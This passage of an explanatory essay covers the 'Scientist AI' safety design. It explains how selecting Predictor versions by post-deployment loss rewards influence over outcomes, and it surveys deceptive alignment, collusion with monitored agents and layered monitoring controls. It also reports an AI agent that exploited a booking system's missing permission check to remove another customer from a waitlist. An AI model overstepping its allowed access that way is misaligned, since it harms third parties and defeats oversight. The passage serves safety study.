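A Predictor can also lack a truth target without having a goal, like the one that answers 50% to every question. As a Guardrail, it would give the same probability of harm whether the system released an answer or withheld it. The estimated increase from releasing it would always be zero, so the Guardrail would never block anything.

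### Choosing versions by what happened next

Developers often train several versions of a network and keep the best one. Under the 2026 design, they can compare versions on the fixed training data but not by the versions' errors after deployment. This restriction may seem too strict, because a version with fewer errors should forecast better.

The random walk in the 2026 paper shows why the rule is needed. Any released probability between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability that the marker moves right. Suppose two versions have the same overall training loss but make different errors, and one answers 50% at every step while the other answers 75%. Either forecast is exactly right once it is released.

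The usual log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On average, the two versions score

- −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats per step for the version that answers 50%
- −0.75 × ln 0.75 − 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 0.562 nats per step for the version that answers 75%

The second version has a lower loss because it pushes the marker to the right, which makes the marker easier to predict. Over 100 steps, it would beat the first version more than 99% of the time. Developers who kept the version with the lower loss would be selecting for influence over the world while believing they were selecting for accuracy.

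Training eight versions independently and keeping one makes a dangerous choice at most eight times as likely, as with best-of-n selection. Repeated rounds can compound this increase.

The posterior target still limits overconfidence in this variant, although selection can favor versions that are further from the posterior. Contextualization still works against imitation, but if the results include users' approval, selection will favor Predictors that please people, which can also lead to flattery. An agent built on such a Predictor would also be harder to control, because the same Predictor supplies the Guardrail's estimates.

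### Which ingredients LawZero credits

When LawZero announced its safety case in July 2026, it said that "two design choices do the work": contextualization and consequence-invariant training, which it called the heart of the case. Contextualization is part of the truth-seeking ingredient, and consequence-invariant training removes goals. LawZero doesn't credit sampling or averaging.

The paper behind the announcement is consistent with this. Its safety theorem and appendices don't mention GFlowNets, which come up only in works the paper cites. One is the causal-graph sampler by Deleu and colleagues. Another is a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite when comparing the Explainer's statements to a language model's written reasoning.

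Sampling matters more to the case for accuracy, but another method could replace it. Coverage is harder to replace because the posterior target requires it and the Guardrail depends on it. LawZero's short list therefore understates the contribution of coverage, but rightly leaves out the sampling method.

The safety argument depends mostly on contextualization, but posterior sampling has the most experimental support. Researchers have compared GFlowNet samples with exact posteriors on small problems, whereas Bengio and colleagues list the empirical validation of contextualization as future work. They suggest asking a Predictor both whether a claim is true and whether someone would make it, then checking that the answers differ where they should. Other tests would involve paraphrasing or translating a question, or looking for contradictions between answers.

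### Which failures outside researchers expect

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared the 2025 design with six other alignment techniques and asked whether any of seven conditions would make each one fail. They looked for overlap in these conditions because safeguards protect much better together when they fail for different reasons. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they share a single cause.

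They concluded that Scientist AI avoids four of the seven conditions:

- **Deceptive alignment**, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. Dung and Mai reason that this requires agency.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model misbehave more widely. They see no reason to expect this in a system trained so differently.
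- **Tasks that are as hard to check as to do.** Techniques that depend on feedback from people or other AIs have trouble with such tasks, but this design doesn't rely on that kind of feedback.
- **Dangerous generalization from alignment training.** Scientist AI was the only one of the seven techniques to avoid this, because it tries to remove the source of misalignment instead of training good behavior.

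None of these reasons involves random sampling, and Dung and Mai mention GFlowNets only as a possible way to implement the design. Their favorable verdicts depend largely on whether the design removes agency, which is the point in dispute. The last verdict also seems too generous. The Predictor has no alignment training to generalize from, but it must still extend factual syntax to subjects such as history. If it generalized badly there, it could go back to reporting what people say.

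Dung and Mai consider the "safety tax" the design's central weakness. They expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong incentive to use something else even if the design were safe. They leave open whether Scientist AI could collude with an agent it was supposed to monitor. They also worry that agency might emerge in a sufficiently capable system, and that a very capable system without goals might still cause catastrophic harm, for instance through misuse.

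Bengio disagrees that the design would sacrifice capability for safety. He told Wiblin that it might be more capable than current models, and that companies were too focused on short-term competition to try it. Wiblin doubted that explanation, since companies would have a commercial reason to invest in a better method.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor need not lose any ability to predict text. To find the probability that the next word is "rain", for example, one could ask it for the probability that the text continues in any of the ways that begin with "rain". This argument shows that the ability can survive in principle, but they have not tested it or shown that it would take little compute. Averaging adds to the compute needed, since an answer based on 100 sampled sets of statements takes at least 100 times as many evaluations as a direct one. According to the summary of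 Bengio's interview, a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars, much more than Canada and Germany have committed. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects could accept a safety tax more easily than private companies.

Other critics have more fundamental doubts about the design. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a Scientist AI could not reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI.

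### Controls around the Predictor

Even an accurate Predictor would address only some of the ways AI agents cause harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, studied recent incidents and identified ten kinds of failure. They attributed two mainly to the AI model, five to the system around it and three to both. Bengio co-wrote the study, so it is partly the designer's own account of what Scientist AI needs rather than an independent assessment.

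In one incident, an Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who was canceling a reservation and removed the person at the front of the line. The user told it to undo this, but it couldn't. A good Predictor might have warned that the action would harm another customer, but the booking service could have prevented the harm without any forecast by checking whether the agent had permission.

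Lu and Bengio therefore place the Predictor inside several other layers of control. Software limits the tools, data and network connections available to the agent, and independent checks confirm what it is authorized to do. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent cannot interfere with the monitor and is less likely to notice it. These controls can catch errors that the Predictor misses, if they don't all depend on the Predictor's estimates.

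They become more important if developers turn the Predictor into an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that developers could do this by asking it for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose a cautious action succeeds 60% of the time and has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a bolder one succeeds 90% of the time and has the chances of harm from the four-theory example. If success and harm are independent, the probability of success without harm is 59.9% for the cautious action and 72.3% for the bolder one.

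An agent that chose the higher figure would take the bold action, despite its 19.7% chance of harm. A separate 5% limit on the chance of harm would block that action, but only if the Predictor's estimate included C and D.
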